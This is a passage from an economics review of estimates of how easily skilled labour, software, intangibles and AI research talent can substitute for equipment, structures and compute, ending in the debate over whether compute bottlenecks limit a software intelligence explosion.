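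Firms that import machines from different countries face different price changes. Suppose one French firm buys its presses from Korea and another from Germany. When oil prices rise, shipping costs rise more for the first firm, for reasons unrelated to its technology or the quality of its staff. Berlingieri and colleagues predict these price changes from fuel prices, distances and means of transport, then examine how firms' use of equipment and labour changes over five years.

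Their main production function gives each input its own parameter: 1.11 for high-skilled labour, 1.28 for low-skilled labour and 1.20 for equipment. The elasticity between two inputs is the product of their parameters divided by the cost-weighted average of all three. The σ between equipment and high-skilled labour therefore lies between 1.04 and 1.20, whatever the weights. When they use the same kind of nest as Krusell and colleagues, their estimate is 1.08.

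These results differ from the American ones in both the gap and the level. Berlingieri and colleagues add up the firms, allowing for sales that move between them, and find an economy-wide gap of about 0.2, about a tenth of what the Krusell estimates imply on the same measure. Equipment became about 44 per cent cheaper relative to low-skilled wages between 1997 and 2007, and they calculate that this raised the skill premium by only about 3 per cent. The older method gives similar results for France and the United States, so the difference is not specific to France.

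The smaller gap seems credible, since the study does not have to assume away other kinds of skill-biased change. The level of the estimates is less certain. The standard error on the 1.08 is 0.15, so a true σ of 0.8 would not be very surprising. Firms can also respond to more expensive machines by buying finished components from a supplier. Such a firm appears to replace machines with people, even though the supplier now uses machines to make the components. Berlingieri and colleagues also sort workers by occupation, not education, and count "qualified workers" as high-skilled along with managers and professionals.

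The table below shows how much skilled labour would make up for lost equipment under each estimate. The figures apply when equipment and skilled labour start with equal shares of their joint income and everything else stays the same.

| Study | Physical input | Data | σ with skilled labour | Skilled labour needed with half the equipment | With a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krusell and colleagues | Equipment | US, 1963–1992 | 0.67 | 2.9 times | thousands of times |
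| Ohanian and colleagues | Equipment, software and research | US, 1963–2019 | 0.76 | 2.4 times | 12 times |
| Taniguchi and Yamada | ICT | 14 countries, 1970–2005 | 0.86 | 2.2 times | 6 times |
| Berlingieri and colleagues | Equipment | French firms, 1990s and 2000s | 1.08 | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |

The choice of study hardly matters for a moderate shortage, but it matters a great deal for a severe one, even between elasticities of 0.67 and 0.76, a difference that economists interested in wages can reasonably call small. Under the alternative estimate of 0.72 by Ohanian and colleagues, having a quarter of the equipment would require 25 times the skilled labour.

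### Other countries, firms and industries

Other evidence on capital-skill complementarity is mixed. Taniguchi and Yamada note that a 2004 study of many countries by Duffy, Papageorgiou and Perez-Sebastian only partly confirmed it. That study had no wage data, so it relied on output and quantities of inputs alone. Berlingieri and colleagues report that most studies of firms, industries and occupations support the hypothesis, but they also cite one recent study that found equipment neutral between skilled and unskilled workers and another that found it more complementary with the unskilled.

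Industries differ widely too. Valdes-Bobes (2025), in *Industry Workforce Heterogeneity and Wage Inequality*, fitted the Krusell model separately to 53 American industries for 1988 to 2018. He found capital-skill complementarity in 44 of them. His estimates of σ between equipment and skilled labour run from about 0.3 to values so high that the two are practically perfect substitutes. Some of that range is surely noise, since each industry has only 31 years of data, but it is still a reason not to apply a national figure to a single industry such as shipbuilding or chipmaking.

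### Machines that replaced craftsmen

Capital-skill complementarity has not always held. In the nineteenth century, many new machines replaced skilled workers. American canneries, for instance, installed equipment that less-skilled workers could tend, partly to escape the high wages and bargaining power of skilled workers.

Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada, in *People and Machines*, measured how the relation between skilled workers and machines changed in US manufacturing between 1860 and 1930. They defined skill as literacy, the only measure of workers' skill before employment that is widely available for the period. Comparing counties directly would be misleading, because literate workers may have moved to places where industry was already changing. Lafortune and colleagues therefore predicted changes in each county's literacy rate from its earlier immigrant population and national arrivals,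 since immigrants tended to settle where people from the same country already lived.

They then examined how manufacturers adjusted their capital. Their main measure, κ (kappa), is the percentage by which capital per illiterate worker rises when the ratio of literate to illiterate people rises by 1 per cent. Given the income shares in their data, capital was more complementary with illiterate workers if κ was below about 0.87, and with literate workers if it was higher. If κ is above one, extra capital lowers what an additional illiterate worker contributes.

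κ is between 0.4 and 0.6 for 1860 to 1890, depending on the controls for differences between industries, and between 1.2 and 1.7 for the decades after 1890. Machines went from helping illiterate workers most to replacing them. If the early period stops at 1880, its κ is about 0.8 and the difference from the later period is not statistically significant, so the exact date and size of the change are uncertain.

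κ is not an elasticity of substitution, but Lafortune and colleagues convert it into one for their simulations. If the elasticity between literate workers and the other inputs is one, their cautious values of κ correspond to a σ between capital and illiterate labour of about 0.5 in the early period and over 4 in the later one. The conversion assumes the elasticity for literate workers, so it provides no estimate of how well they could replace machines.

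The most likely explanation for the change is that factories began to work differently. Early factories split a craftsman's job into simple tasks around a machine, whereas later plants with continuous production needed people who could read instructions and keep complicated equipment running. The evidence did not support several other explanations. Counties did not simply switch to different industries, and the types of job that literate people did had not changed in a way that could produce the result. The change was also no smaller where the older immigrant groups made up more of the foreign-born population.

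Illiterate immigrants who came after 1897 raised the relative supply of illiterate labour by about 35 per cent. In the simulations, this lowers illiterate workers' relative wages by at most 7 per cent with the newer production methods, but by as much as 35 per cent with the older ones. So an elasticity can change radically within a generation, and estimates from 1963 to 2019 apply to the machines in use during those years.

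### From graduates to AI

The most obvious problem with applying these estimates to AI is that graduates also do physical work, which an AI system without a body can't do. So σ between AI alone and equipment is probably lower than the estimates for graduates, unless AI is much better than graduates at finding ways to manage with fewer machines.

The more encouraging figure of 1.7 for unskilled labour is even less suitable, for the same reason. Taniguchi and Yamada's 2022 study comes a little closer to separating physical from mental skills because it divides workers by sex as well as skill. It finds that ICT is more complementary with women's labour than with men's, which fits their hypothesis that computers complement communication skills and tend to replace physical ones. But sex is a crude proxy for what people do at work, and this study also covers computers rather than machine tools.

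σ_S may also change because machines have become better at replacing skilled workers, which doesn't show that skilled workers can replace machines. If Ohanian and colleagues are right that machine learning has begun to do graduates' work, σ_S rises because computers, which are part of equipment, can replace graduates. In the CES function, substitution works equally well in both directions, so a higher σ_S would also imply that graduates can more easily replace equipment in general, even though a program that drafts contracts doesn't make it easier to run a steelworks with fewer furnaces.

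The data also cover the opposite of the change that AI might bring. From 1963 to 2017, equipment in the United States grew about 80-fold and the number of skilled workers less than eightfold, so equipment per skilled worker rose more than tenfold. A tenfold increase in cognitive work with no new equipment would bring the ratio back to roughly its 1963 level. The economy has had that ratio before, but economists have never seen an economy move in that direction, or use today's production methods with so little equipment per skilled worker.

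## Can software, research and other intangible capital replace equipment and buildings?

Estimates for intangible capital are the most direct evidence on whether knowledge can replace equipment and structures, because software and research results, unlike graduates, do no physical work. These estimates of σ range from 0.06 to 2.8, and grouping the inputs differently can change the result from well below one to well above one, even with the same data.

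### Three answers from one European database

*On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital* (Jerbashian, 2024) used national accounts data covering the whole economies of nine euro-area countries from 1996 to 2020. Jerbashian divided inputs into labour; ICT equipment, such as computers; intellectual property (IP) capital, such as software, patents and research; and "traditional capital", which is all other equipment and structures. He combined ICT and IP capital into one bundle because computers and software work together. He then estimated the production function and the price equations jointly, as Klump and colleagues did for the United States.

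In his main version, labour and the ICT–IP bundle form a composite that excludes traditional capital. The estimated σ between traditional capital and this composite is 0.745 (standard error 0.009), and the estimate for the United States is 0.724 (standard error 0.024).

Jerbashian also tried two other nests. When labour and traditional capital form a composite, σ between that composite and the ICT–IP bundle is 1.582 (standard error 0.142). When the ICT–IP bundle and traditional capital share a nest, with labour outside it, σ between the two kinds of capital is 1.127 (0.015). The bundle is a gross substitute for traditional capital in both of these nests but a gross complement in the earlier one, although the countries and years are the same in all three.

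These figures come from a December 2024 draft. In the published paper, which has the same title, Jerbashian (2026) still finds that traditional capital is a complement of labour and that ICT and IP together are a substitute for it. However, the draft's elasticities implied a σ of almost 1.4 between labour and all capital combined, while the published value is below one. The draft value was odd because it was higher than both of the main elasticities behind it, 0.745 and 1.187. The first of these is still below one in the published paper, but its exact value is less certain than a standard error of 0.009 suggests.

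In an earlier version with the same title, Jerbashian (2022) estimated the main nest separately for five countries. The estimates of σ were 0.59 for the United Kingdom, 0.69 for Germany, 0.73 for the United States, 0.74 for Japan and 0.77 for Spain. Their similarity is limited evidence, because each estimate uses only 22 to 24 yearly observations and all five impose the same nest. For the United States and Japan, the model also predicts the rental price of traditional capital worse than a constant would.

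### Why the grouping can reverse the result

Labour, the ICT–IP bundle and traditional capital can be paired in three ways. A two-level nested function has only two elasticities, so two of the pairs must share one.

In the main nest, traditional capital has the same σ with software as with labour. Labour earns about 92 per cent of the composite's income, so it dominates the estimate. The 0.745 is therefore close to another estimate for capital and labour, and it provides little evidence about software or patents. In the second nest, the ICT–IP bundle has the same σ with traditional capital as with labour, and labour earns about 69 per cent of the combined income of those two inputs. The 1.582 probably reflects how well computers and programs replace labour more than how well they replace traditional capital.

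Only the third nest has a separate elasticity of substitution between the ICT–IP bundle and traditional capital, but it requires assuming that a computer program and a warehouse are equally good at replacing a worker.

Biased technical change makes the choice harder still. Between 1996 and 2020, the rental price of IP capital barely moved relative to that of traditional capital, but the stock of IP capital grew about 1.8 percentage points a year faster. Prices can't explain that growth, so technical change has to, and it can do so in two opposite ways:

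| σ between IP and traditional capital | Technical change that fits the trends |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Traditional capital's efficiency grows 3.6% a year faster |
| 1.5 | IP capital's efficiency grows 3.6% a year faster |

Statisticians already try to count better software as more software, so the measured stock should include much of software's improvement. The fact that software has improved faster than buildings is therefore weaker support for the second story than it may seem. The long-run trends fit both rows equally well, so the estimate depends on short-run movements in imputed rental prices.

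### Can fit or theory choose between the nests?

The second nest fits the European data best, with a log-likelihood (a standard measure of fit) of 2,456, against 2,262 for the main nest and 2,177 for the third. These figures are comparable because all three versions have seven parameters and use the same 219 observations for each equation. The gap is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because successive years in one country are far from independent observations.

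The main nest explains 97 per cent of the variation in wages, more than the others do. The third explains 97 per cent of the variation in the rental price of traditional capital but only 2 per cent for IP capital, and these are the two prices that matter most for this question.

The second nest's estimates imply that the efficiency of traditional capital fell by about 10 per cent a year, so that by 2020 a machine or building would do about a twelfth of the work it did in 1996. This implausible rate doesn't rule out the nest, because σ between labour and traditional capital is 0.993. When σ is so close to one, the data can identify the combined progress of the two inputs but hardly how it divides between them, and a rise of 5 per cent a year in labour's efficiency almost cancels the fall. The main nest also has strange rates, including ICT equipment whose efficiency more than doubles every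 year. Jerbashian acknowledges that the negative rates are hard to explain, and suggests that firms may not fully use some of their capital or that changing markups may distort the estimates.

Jerbashian prefers the main nest on theoretical grounds. Research on automation treats computers and software as ways of doing tasks that workers would otherwise do. That is a good reason to give labour and the ICT–IP bundle their own elasticity, but not to assume that software and workers are equally good at replacing a building. He also finds the other nests less appealing because they make traditional capital and the ICT–IP bundle substitutes, but that is not evidence on whether they are.

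Neither fit nor theory settles the value of σ. The best-fitting production function gives a σ of about 1.6, but few economists would accept a function for its fit alone when the alternatives have such different implications for technical change.

### What a σ above one would require

Even in the most favourable nest, it is hard to replace buildings and machines with software. In the European data, labour earns about 65 per cent of income, traditional capital 29 per cent and the ICT–IP bundle between 5 and 6 per cent. Because the bundle's share is only about a fifth of traditional capital's, the bundle has to grow by a much larger percentage than traditional capital shrinks to keep output the same.

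The table shows how much the ICT–IP bundle would have to grow to keep output constant after a loss of traditional capital, with labour and technology unchanged.

| Nest | σ between the ICT–IP bundle and traditional capital | Bundle needed with half the traditional capital | With a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour with ICT–IP | 0.745 | 31 times | 740 times |
| Labour with traditional capital | 1.582 | 10 times | 31 times |
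| ICT–IP with traditional capital | 1.127 | 20 times | 160 times |

The stock of ICT equipment in these countries roughly tripled over the whole period and the stock of IP capital a little more than doubled, so all the figures in the last two columns are far outside the data. Under the estimates for graduates, halving the equipment required only two to three times as much skilled labour, largely because that calculation gave equipment and skilled labour equal shares of their joint income. If AI cognition came to earn a much larger share than software does now, the multiples would fall.

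In the European data, the elasticity of substitution between ICT equipment and IP capital is 0.95 to 0.97 in every nest, with standard errors below 0.005. Because ICT equipment is physical capital, this is a rare estimate of substitution between intangible capital and a purely physical input.

The estimate of 0.96 is probably too high. Between 1996 and 2020, the rental price of ICT equipment fell by about 7 per cent a year relative to that of IP capital, but the stock of ICT equipment grew only about 1.5 percentage points a year faster. With no biased technical change, those trends imply a σ of 0.2. If the efficiency of ICT equipment grew 4 per cent a year faster than that of IP capital, they imply 0.5. The model reaches 0.96 only with the extraordinary efficiency growth already mentioned. Rental prices started unusually high because computers were losing value so quickly in 1996, but even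 if the fall had been smaller, a σ near one would still require very rapid technical change. In any case, an elasticity for computers in general is a poor guide to research computing, and even less useful for industrial equipment such as blast furnaces.

### Intangibles need skilled people

Velic (2023), in *Factor Substitution Possibilities, Labor Share Dynamics, and Inequality*, used the same database for 25 countries, mostly from 1995 to 2015, and also divided workers by skill, counting those with a university degree as skilled. Intangible capital covers software, databases, research and a few smaller items such as artistic originals, while tangible capital includes computers as well as machines, vehicles and structures. These categories match the distinction between knowledge and physical capital more closely than Jerbashian's do.

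Velic groups skilled labour, tangible capital and intangible capital in two ways, keeping unskilled labour separate in both. When he pairs skilled labour with intangible capital, σ between that pair and tangible capital is 1.273 (standard error 0.082), which implies that the pair can replace tangible capital fairly easily. When he pairs skilled labour with tangible capital, σ between that pair and intangible capital is 0.064 (0.009), which implies that extra software and research add very little output without more skilled labour and tangible capital.

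The elasticities inside the inner nests make the two results less contradictory than they seem. In the nesting where tangible capital substitutes for skilled labour and intangibles together, skilled labour and intangibles are strong complements, with a σ of 0.293 (0.034). In the other nesting, tangible capital and skilled labour are mild substitutes, with a σ of 1.155 (0.032).

On Velic's averages, unskilled labour earns 38 per cent of income, tangible capital about 34 per cent, skilled labour about 22 per cent and intangible capital about 6 per cent. With the 1.273 nest, if an economy lost half its tangible capital and kept the same number of unskilled workers, about 2.1 times as much of both skilled labour and intangible capital would make up for the loss. Unlimited intangible capital with the original skilled labour would make up for losing only 7 per cent of tangible capital, while unlimited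 skilled labour with the original intangible capital would not quite make up for losing half.

If the nest has an elasticity of substitution of 0.064, unlimited intangible capital would make up for the loss of about 1 per cent of physical capital. Skilled labour would have to rise about 2.5 times to make up for the loss of half the physical capital, but intangible capital would not have to increase.

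Both arrangements therefore imply that software and research can replace very little tangible capital unless skilled work increases too. The effect of AI on the need for tangible capital would then depend on whether it adds skilled work. A system that only gives existing engineers a larger library of programs is like intangible capital, and these estimates suggest it would do little to relieve a shortage of factories. If the system stores what engineers know and also does their work, it is more like an increase in both intangible capital and skilled work.

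There are still good reasons to doubt the exact values. In Velic's data, the rental price of intangible capital rose by 4.7 per cent a year relative to that of tangible capital, yet the stock of intangibles grew about 1.3 per cent a year faster. In the model, only technical change can explain this. In the first arrangement, the efficiency of intangible capital rises by about 4 per cent a year, while in the second it falls slightly. The second also implies that the efficiency of graduates grows by about 10 per cent a year, which seems far too fast. But the usual statistical tests don't reject either arrangement.

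The price series may be part of the problem. Velic imputes rental prices from government bond yields, depreciation and changes in asset prices, and bond yields fell sharply over the period. Suppose a building loses 4 per cent of its value each year and a program loses 25 per cent, with stable prices for both. If the interest rate falls from 7 to 1 per cent, the annual cost of a building worth £100 falls from £11 to £5, while that of a program worth the same falls from £32 to £26. The program goes from about three times the building's cost to more than five times, although neither technology has changed. Jerbashian instead calculates the rate of return that accounts for all capital income, and finds almost no change in the relative rental price of IP and traditional capital. The studies differ in the countries and years they cover, but not by enough to dismiss the gap between their results.

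### Software and machines in Korean factories

Aum and Shin (2022), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, used South Korea's 2015 economic census to measure equipment and software separately in individual manufacturing establishments, which national accounts group with the rest of the economy. This was possible because, under Korean accounting rules, firms record the software they buy as an asset.

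Aum and Shin compared how factories in different regions divided their costs between payroll, equipment and software. Wages vary between regions, but a given lathe or program costs about the same, so employers in high-wage regions have more reason to replace workers. Aum and Shin left out structures because the price of a building also varies between regions.

High wages might be a result of local technology rather than a cause of firms' choices. To deal with this, the study used a shift-share instrument based on the national growth of service industries. Research and business support services account for most of the instrument's effect. This may be a weakness because places with many such firms may also have manufacturers that are unusually good at using software.

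With this instrument, σ between equipment and labour is 0.493 (standard error 0.153), and σ between software and labour is 1.697 (0.229). Other methods give 0.27 to 0.66 for equipment and 1.1 to 2.5 for software. Aum and Shin (2024) report 0.6 and 1.6 in a later version with the same title, and ZEW's seminar announcement for *Is Software Eating the World?* gives 0.3 and 1.6. The equipment estimate varies between versions but stays below one.

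Aum and Shin's result for software against equipment is much less secure. Their main nest combines equipment and labour and puts software outside, so software has the same σ with equipment as with labour, 1.697. When they instead combined software and labour and put equipment outside, the σ between equipment and the other two inputs was 0.491 (0.153), making software and equipment clear complements. The σ between software and labour fell to 1.155 (0.197), which is no longer distinguishable from one.

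The comparison across regions can't show which of these answers is right. Every factory faces the same price of software relative to equipment, so price gives no factory a reason to substitute one for the other. The data show only how the use of each responds to wages, and the estimated elasticity between software and equipment depends on the assumed nesting of the production function. Measuring that elasticity directly would require firms that pay different relative prices for software and machines, perhaps because of a tax credit that covers only one of them.

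Using all intangible and all tangible assets instead of software and equipment raises the estimated σ between intangible capital and the combination of tangible capital and labour to 2.815 (0.434), the highest of the estimates here.

### The estimates side by side

A plus sign in the table joins inputs that form a composite.

| Study | Data | Exact pair compared | σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
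| Jerbashian | Nine European countries, 1996–2020, whole economy | Traditional capital and (labour + ICT + IP) | 0.745 | 0.009 |
| Jerbashian | United States, 1997–2020, whole economy | Traditional capital and (labour + ICT + IP) | 0.724 | 0.024 |
| Jerbashian | Nine European countries | (ICT + IP) and (labour + traditional capital) | 1.582 | 0.142 |
| Jerbashian | Nine European countries | (ICT + IP) and traditional capital | 1.127 | 0.015 |
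| Jerbashian | Nine European countries, main nest | ICT equipment and IP | 0.961 | 0.003 |
| Velic | 25 countries, mainly 1995–2015, whole economy | Tangible capital and (skilled labour + intangibles) | 1.273 | 0.082 |
| Velic | 25 countries | Intangibles and (tangible capital + skilled labour) | 0.064 | 0.009 |
| Aum and Shin | Korean manufacturing, 2015 | Software and (equipment + labour) | 1.697 | 0.229 |
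| Aum and Shin | Korean manufacturing, 2015 | Equipment and (software + labour) | 0.491 | 0.153 |
| Aum and Shin | Korean manufacturing, 2015 | Intangibles and (tangible capital + labour) | 2.815 | 0.434 |

The standard errors are calculated assuming that each nest is correct, so they don't include uncertainty about which nest to use. Jerbashian's first and third estimates for Europe are dozens of standard errors apart, so at least one of them can't be the true elasticity between software and buildings, however small its standard error.

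The disagreement is partly systematic, however. Estimates of σ are well above one between intangible or ICT–IP capital and a composite of other inputs that includes workers in general, but below one between physical capital and such a composite. Labour is the largest input in both composites, so we would expect this pattern if software replaces workers fairly easily and machines do not. The pattern does not show how easily software replaces machines.

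### Differences between Japanese industries

*Complementarity and Substitutability between Tangible and Intangible Capital* (Hosono, Miyakawa and colleagues, 2016) avoids having to choose which inputs to nest together. For each industry, it estimates a Cobb-Douglas function with an added term, the product of the logarithms of tangible and intangible capital. The data cover Japanese firms with more than 50 employees from 2000 to 2013, and intangible capital is measured as software, research and advertising.

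The coefficient on that term, β, measures how intangible capital changes the percentage increase in output that a firm gets from each extra per cent of machines and buildings, which is different from an elasticity of substitution. Firms with more intangible capital get a larger increase if β is positive and a smaller one if it is negative.

Hosono and colleagues call the two kinds of capital complements if a fall in the cost of intangibles leads a firm to hold more tangible capital, with its labour fixed. The firm can expand its output in response, and a growing firm tends to buy more of both. By this test, the two are complements even when β is zero, although σ is then one. They can therefore be complements in this sense and still be gross substitutes in a CES function.

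The estimates differed widely between industries. Tangible and intangible capital were more complementary in industries with higher total value added and, less clearly, in those with smaller firms. Manufacturing did not differ significantly from other industries, which is some evidence against treating factories as an entirely separate case. But the comparison is between industry averages, so a steelworks and a printer could still be at opposite ends of the range.

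Firms' investment looks more like substitution. Where β is zero, 10 per cent faster growth in intangible capital went with about 3 per cent slower growth in tangible capital. Even among makers of specialised machinery, where β was relatively high, tangible capital growth was about 2.6 per cent slower. Hosono and colleagues find this puzzling and suspect that a shortage of finance is partly responsible. A firm with a limited budget that spends more on software has less to spend on machines, even if the software can't do a machine's job. Consistent with this explanation, the pattern was stronger among firms with less tangible capital, which probably find it harder to borrow.

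Even after allowing for the fall in tangible capital, Hosono and colleagues calculate that 1 per cent more intangible capital would raise output by about 0.12 per cent across the industries in their data. Part of this gain could come from advertising, which can raise a firm's sales without reducing the number of machines it needs. Advertising would not help an economy cut off from imported machine tools to make up for the shortage.

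Research may even increase the need for physical capital. Hosono and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Saul Lach and Mark Schankerman of 191 American firms in science-based industries. Spending on research helped to predict later investment in plant and equipment, but investment in plant did not help to predict research. This would make sense if firms need new machines to put new ideas into practice. A 2001 study by Chiao with a wider sample concluded instead that each kind of investment affects the other.

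### Bank branches and steelworks

Velic explains the substitution between tangible capital and knowledge with examples from services. Websites have replaced shops and bank branches, and online appointments have replaced some consulting rooms and clinics. Software and skilled work could replace these buildings because people used them mainly to exchange information. A website cannot replace a steelworks, which has to heat and shape metal.

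National accounts add together cases where intangible capital replaces tangible capital and cases where it does not. If a country closes half its bank branches and spends the savings on software, tangible capital falls, intangible capital rises and output may stay the same. An economist who uses only the national totals will estimate a higher elasticity of substitution (σ), even though factories still need as many machines as before.

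Velic counts homes as tangible capital, as Jerbashian did in his 2022 version. The income from a home is mostly rent, which depends on interest rates and planning rules as well as on producers' decisions. Changes in the housing market therefore affect the estimated elasticity, which readers might assume describes factories.

Manufacturing data exclude banks and houses, but the elasticity of substitution (σ) for manufacturing as a whole can still be much higher than for a single plant. In the Korean data, Aum and Shin give the movement of production between firms a weight of 0.17 to 0.19. With a weight of 0.18, a σ of 0.49 between equipment and labour inside each firm, and customers who buy 3 per cent less when a firm raises its price by 1 per cent, the formula for adding up plants gives a σ of about 0.95 for manufacturing as a whole, leaving aside a small adjustment for software. The firm-level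 figure of 0.49 is still the better guide for a buyer who needs steel plate of a particular grade.

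## Can more research talent make up for fewer laboratories and computers?

Research at AI companies is a closer proxy for AI cognition than software or patents are. It combines human thinking with experiments run on computers, and AI systems have begun to do some of the thinking. The physical input is research compute, the amount of calculation a company's chips do for experiments.

The elasticity of substitution (σ) between research talent and computers has attracted attention because of a possible feedback loop. If AI systems matched human researchers, they could discover better algorithms. The same chips could then run more AI researchers, which could discover algorithms faster still. A runaway version of this loop, with no new chips, is called a software intelligence explosion. If σ is below one, a fixed stock of chips caps research output, however much cognition is added.

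### Four companies, two elasticities

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Only DeepMind's data cover the whole period, and the regressions use just 27 yearly observations.

Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. They took wages for DeepMind, and for OpenAI's early years, from financial statements, and estimated the rest from job advertisements, salary websites, visa records and news reports. For the price of compute, they used cloud rental rates from the research group Epoch AI, adjusted them for the speed of each chip, and guessed which chips each company was using. They also used Epoch's records of published models for training compute, the computation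 used to build the models themselves. They had no comparable source for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that The Information, a news site, had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

Their simple version compares input ratios with relative prices, as many studies of capital and labour do:

log(K/H) = constant + σ·log(w/r).

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The estimate compares each company only with itself over time. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose by an even larger percentage, so the estimate of σ is 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 when Whitfill and Wu include their uncertainty about the data. Even with the larger error, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.9.

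Their other version starts from the idea that researchers need experiments, not raw calculation, and that a useful experiment has to be fairly close in size to the largest current models. If T is training compute, the company can run E = x·K/T such experiments. The factor x allows for lessons from smaller ones: if an experiment a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. Each experiment then costs r·T/x. Replacing compute and its price with experiments and their price gives

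log(E/H) = constant + σ·log(w·x/(r·T)),

which rearranges to

log(K/H) = constant + σ·log(w/r) + (1−σ)·log T.

As long as x doesn't change, it is part of the constant. The important change is the last term. Suppose the price of compute halves while the largest models come to need eight times as much compute. An experiment at the frontier then costs four times as much. If every researcher needs a fixed number of experiments, σ is zero and compute per researcher has to rise eightfold, whatever happens to prices. The rise in compute then seems to come from working on bigger models rather than from falling prices.

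This version gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when uncertainty about the data is included. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the larger standard error, the estimate is also compatible with values up to about 0.7.

The two estimates have very different implications for a company that loses half its research compute. If researchers and compute start with equal shares of cost, 1.6 times as much cognitive labour would keep research going at the same pace when σ is 2.58, but no amount of extra labour would be enough when σ is near zero.

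### Why neither figure is secure

The most serious problem is the assumption that K is always a third of T. It makes the number of frontier experiments the same in every company and every year, and it puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Having training compute on both sides helps to explain why the frontier version appears to account for 98 per cent of the variation in compute per employee.

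Whitfill and Wu argue that if the simple version were right, adding training compute (T) to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ. The estimate changes drastically, which seems to favour the frontier version. But when K is a copy of T, adding T controls for part of the outcome, which would tend to lower the estimate even if the simple version were right.

The ratio itself is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. That is nine units of experimental compute for each unit of final training, rather than a third of a unit. The Information probably classed some experimental spending as training.

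The error biases σ only if the true ratio of research to training compute changed over time. Suppose wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute. The simple version should then have given a σ of 3.6 if the ratio also rose tenfold, or 1.6 if it fell to a tenth.

The estimate also depends on how compute is priced. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the cost of compute differently, the simple version gives 0.89 (standard error 0.10). They describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but this one is below one rather than above it, although not by a statistically significant margin. Better algorithms also complicate the estimate, because they make each unit of compute more productive. If algorithms improved twice as fast as compute became cheaper, adjusting both the price and the quantity of compute for this would lower the 2.58 to about 1.5.

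Both versions also assume that companies minimise their costs at the going wage and rental rate. Suppose a company spends more on compute than on staff, even though doubling its staff would speed up its research by 50 per cent and doubling its compute would speed it up by only 18 per cent. Either its managers are making a large mistake or a new researcher costs more than a salary, because a company growing very fast also has to find, train and manage its recruits. Big buyers of chips may also get bulk discounts that don't appear in the published rental rates. These gaps between measured and actual costs probably widened as the companies grew, so comparing each company with itself over time doesn't remove them.

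σ may also have changed, since the industry changed so much. With data from 2020 onwards only, the estimates fall to 1.49 in the simple version and −0.77 in the frontier version. The drop would fit a declining σ, but with 16 observations it could easily be noise.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers would need very good judgement, because doubling one input has much the same effect whether σ is 0.5 or 2. The two values would be easier to tell apart in experiments that changed staff or compute by much more.

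### How tight is the bottleneck?

Epoch acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's figure of about 0.7 for capital and labour in US manufacturing. With that figure, it concluded that a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that σ is probably higher in AI research, most likely between 0.83 and 1. The table shows how much faster research could go with compute fixed. Davidson gives cognitive labour and compute equal weights. In the third column, researchers instead account for a third of costs, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models.

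| σ | Maximum speed-up, equal shares | Maximum speed-up, researchers' share one third | Speed-up from 1,000 times the cognitive labour, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 | 10 |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 | 58 | 18 |
| 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling | 32 |

Davidson works backwards from the maximum speeds to σ. He finds it implausible that unlimited, superintelligent researchers could speed up progress by less than ten times, and somewhat implausible that they would manage less than 30. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, speed up every piece of code and come up with much better ideas. These figures are informed judgements, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, not measurements. The implied σ also depends on the shares. If researchers' share is a third, even a maximum of ten requires a σ of about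 0.85.

He also points out that manufacturing estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would multiply cognitive labour by thousands or more. That is a good reason to distrust Epoch's 0.7, but it applies equally to any other constant σ, including his own.

Manufacturing data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one. The median answer was six times. However, in a CES function a cleverer researcher counts as several ordinary ones, so the same ceiling applies. Cleverer researchers raise the ceiling only if they get more from each unit of compute, for instance by designing better experiments.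 That seems likely, but it would augment the physical input rather than raise σ.

Perhaps his best argument is that AI can improve in several ways, and a company needs only one that uses little compute. If large experiments become the obstacle, researchers can turn to better training data or to software that helps existing models use tools. The relevant σ is then that of the most favourable route, provided researchers don't run out of ideas for it. He adds, as a toy example, that unlimited AI researchers could work through an experiment's calculations in their heads. But those researchers would themselves run on chips, so this would save no compute.

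Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10 to 40 per cent. It defines such an explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. Davidson says that values of σ between 0.83 and 1 make little difference in the early stages. But in the table, the results for 0.83 and 1 differ by a factor of three after a thousandfold rise in cognitive labour, which isn't negligible, and by a factor of 16 after a 100,000-fold rise.

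### When better algorithms help both inputs

All these calculations hold compute fixed and raise only cognition. An alternative approach drops the CES function and builds on Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, in which past discoveries affect the pace of new ones. With A as the stock of algorithmic ideas and L as the number of researchers, new ideas arrive at the rate

dA/dt = c·A^(−β)·(A^κ·K)^α·(A^δ·L)^λ.

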